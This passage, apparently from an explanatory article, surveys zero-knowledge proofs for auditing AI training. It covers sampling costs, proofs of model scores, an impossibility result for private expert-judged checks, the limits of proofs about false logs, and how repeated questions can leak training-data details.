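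Peigné and colleagues keep the GPUs' own arithmetic and check a sample of the entries. If a fraction f of the entries is wrong, the probability that k random checks miss all of the wrong ones is (1 - f)^k. With f = 1% and k = 4,605, this probability is about 1 in 10^20. With f = 0.1%, the auditor needs ten times as many checks to reach the same probability.

Proving one full step would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000. Proving all 1.15 million steps of a run like Meta's would take 16,384 GPUs about 55 years, so the auditor samples steps as well as entries. A realistic mix of small and large checks would cost about $326,000, or 0.33% of a $100 million training budget. Preparing for the audit would add another 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the GPUs have to give identical results every time.

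These figures are estimates, except for the slowdown, which Peigné and colleagues measured on a much smaller model. The figures also depend on a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation of how each weight should change) in the GPUs' native arithmetic. Nobody has demonstrated such a proof, and the researchers call it the riskiest milestone in their plan. Their first target is a language model with a million parameters. If the proof turns out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol, and their estimate of about 36 months to a deployable proof of concept would no longer hold.

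### What developers can prove today

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves a fact about the finished model instead of its training, so the proof doesn't have to cover backpropagation. The auditor and developer first agree on how to score the model, such as by how well it predicts the next word. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights.

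Proving time doesn't grow with the length of training. Liang and colleagues calculated that proving a 512-token test would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. They benchmarked the main operations separately on synthetic inputs and added up the results. The proof can't replace a training log because it doesn't show where the weights came from. A developer could pass the check with a model trained on stolen books or trained with twice the declared compute.

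*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) compares overhead across the field. It cites VeriLoRA, which proves single LoRA steps on models with 3 to 13 billion parameters in 122 to 249 seconds, about a thousand times longer than the steps take to run. The systems in the table prove different things on different hardware, so the times show only the rough scale.

| Source | What the proof covers | Model size | Proving time |
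|---|---|---|---|
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | One training step on one image | 3.5 million parameters | 47.5 to 328 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues | One LoRA step | Not reported | 16.8 to 31.2 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, cited by Xia and colleagues | One LoRA step | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Attestable, cited by Xia and colleagues | Text written by a model | 31 billion | 0.019 seconds per token |
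| Peigné and colleagues | One step of full training, by sampling | 405 billion | About 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs (estimate) |

Proofs also need a lot of memory because they have to account for every intermediate number. For a LoRA step on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, and the work fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles one layer at a time. In tests by Xia and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model was too large for a 40-gigabyte GPU but ran on an 80-gigabyte one.

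### Checks that need an outside judgement

All the proofs so far concern calculations a program can carry out alone, but some questions about a dataset need a person or a laboratory. For example, a regulator might ask whether a biosecurity expert would consider any document in the manifest dangerous. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that no general method can answer such questions in zero knowledge, even if both sides can spend far longer on the proof than on the original check.

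The argument uses a table of random bits with 2^m rows and m columns. Anyone can look up a bit, but only by naming its row. The prover claims to know a row that contains only zeros and wants to keep that row secret. In about 37% of such tables, no such row exists. A cheating prover can then pick any row, pretend that it is all zeros, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. A verifier that never looks at that row sees exactly what it would see if the claim were true, so it accepts. The verifier can catch the cheat only by looking at the row, so an honest prover must let the verifier learn which row it is.

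In the biosecurity example, the expert corresponds to the table. To confirm what the expert thinks of a document, the regulator has to ask about it, which requires knowing what the document contains. Chiesa and colleagues show that debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first, doesn't help. If both systems know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only one does, its opponent and the judge can pool what they learn, as a single verifier would.

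Some questions may still have private proofs despite the theorem. The expert can also get around it by signing each answer together with the document it concerns. The developer then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid signature for every document under the root, and that every answer was "not dangerous". The regulator needs only the expert's public key. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for any such check and that the regulator can verify the proof quickly.

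The expert still sees every document, and the regulator must trust the expert to sign honest answers and protect the signing key. The expert might also answer differently when shown the same document again, so a developer could submit it several times and keep only the favourable answer, unless the expert records earlier requests.

Another option is to replace the expert with a public classifier, which is an ordinary program. Peigné and colleagues propose this for promises about training data, such as a maximum share of documents that the classifier flags. But if the developer has the classifier before it commits to the dataset, it can reword dangerous documents until they pass.

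### True proofs about false logs

Like an inclusion proof, a zero-knowledge proof can't show that the log is true or complete. A developer that recorded half its real FLOP counts can still give a valid proof that the recorded total is under the limit, and one that left a pirated book collection out of the manifest can still prove that the manifest contains no pirated books. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against data manipulated before training.

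Signatures from suppliers would help with some false entries, because the developer could prove that each licence in the manifest came from the publisher. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit of such evidence with a weather report. A system can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it rained.

Hidden entries also make it harder to find problems by accident. An official who opens a manifest entry might notice that a newspaper article has a licence meant for open-source software. A proof that every licence is on the permitted list would not reveal this error, because the list includes that licence. With hidden entries, the regulator has to anticipate each problem and write a precise test for it. It could open a small random sample of entries alongside the proofs to look for problems it hadn't anticipated.

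### What the answers reveal

Zero-knowledge proofs still reveal the answer to each question. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a question could ask for the training data, in which case the developer might refuse to take part. The answers to several narrower questions can together reveal the same data.

The unopened log entry d2 has 1.7 billion possible versions. With a secret salt, nobody can find the right version by hashing. But a regulator who can ask yes-or-no questions about the entry, such as "is the loss above 2.0?", can halve the possibilities each time and recover the entire entry with 31 questions. Similarly, a regulator who knows that a run took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP can find the total to within 1% by asking eight questions about whether it exceeds a certain number.

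Totals over large groups are no safer if the groups overlap. Suppose a developer won't disclose how much data each of three suppliers provided, but answers questions about pairs:

```
A + B = 50 million items
B + C = 70 million items
A + C = 60 million items
```

Adding the three answers and halving the result gives 90 million items for all three. Subtracting each pair's total from 90 million gives 20 million for A, 30 million for B and 40 million for C.

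A model's score can reveal training data too. Liang and colleagues suggest asking for the score on a single text, because an unusually good score can indicate the model memorised it. A rights holder could test for a particular article, and a rival could test a list of datasets it suspects the developer bought.

The developer can't detect someone testing guesses against hashes, but it sees every question, so it can keep count and refuse any that would reveal too much in combination with earlier ones. A refusal can also reveal information. If a developer normally confirms that a publisher's articles are absent but refuses to answer about one publisher, the regulator will suspect that this publisher's articles are in the dataset.

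Agreeing on the questions before training is safer. Peigné and colleagues do this by attaching a list of promises to the initial commitment. The developer can also combine several conditions into one proof, for example that compute was below the limit, every licence was permitted and no step was missing. If all the conditions hold, the regulator learns only that they do. If the developer can't produce the proof, the regulator doesn't know which condition failed and has to ask narrower questions or open entries to find out.
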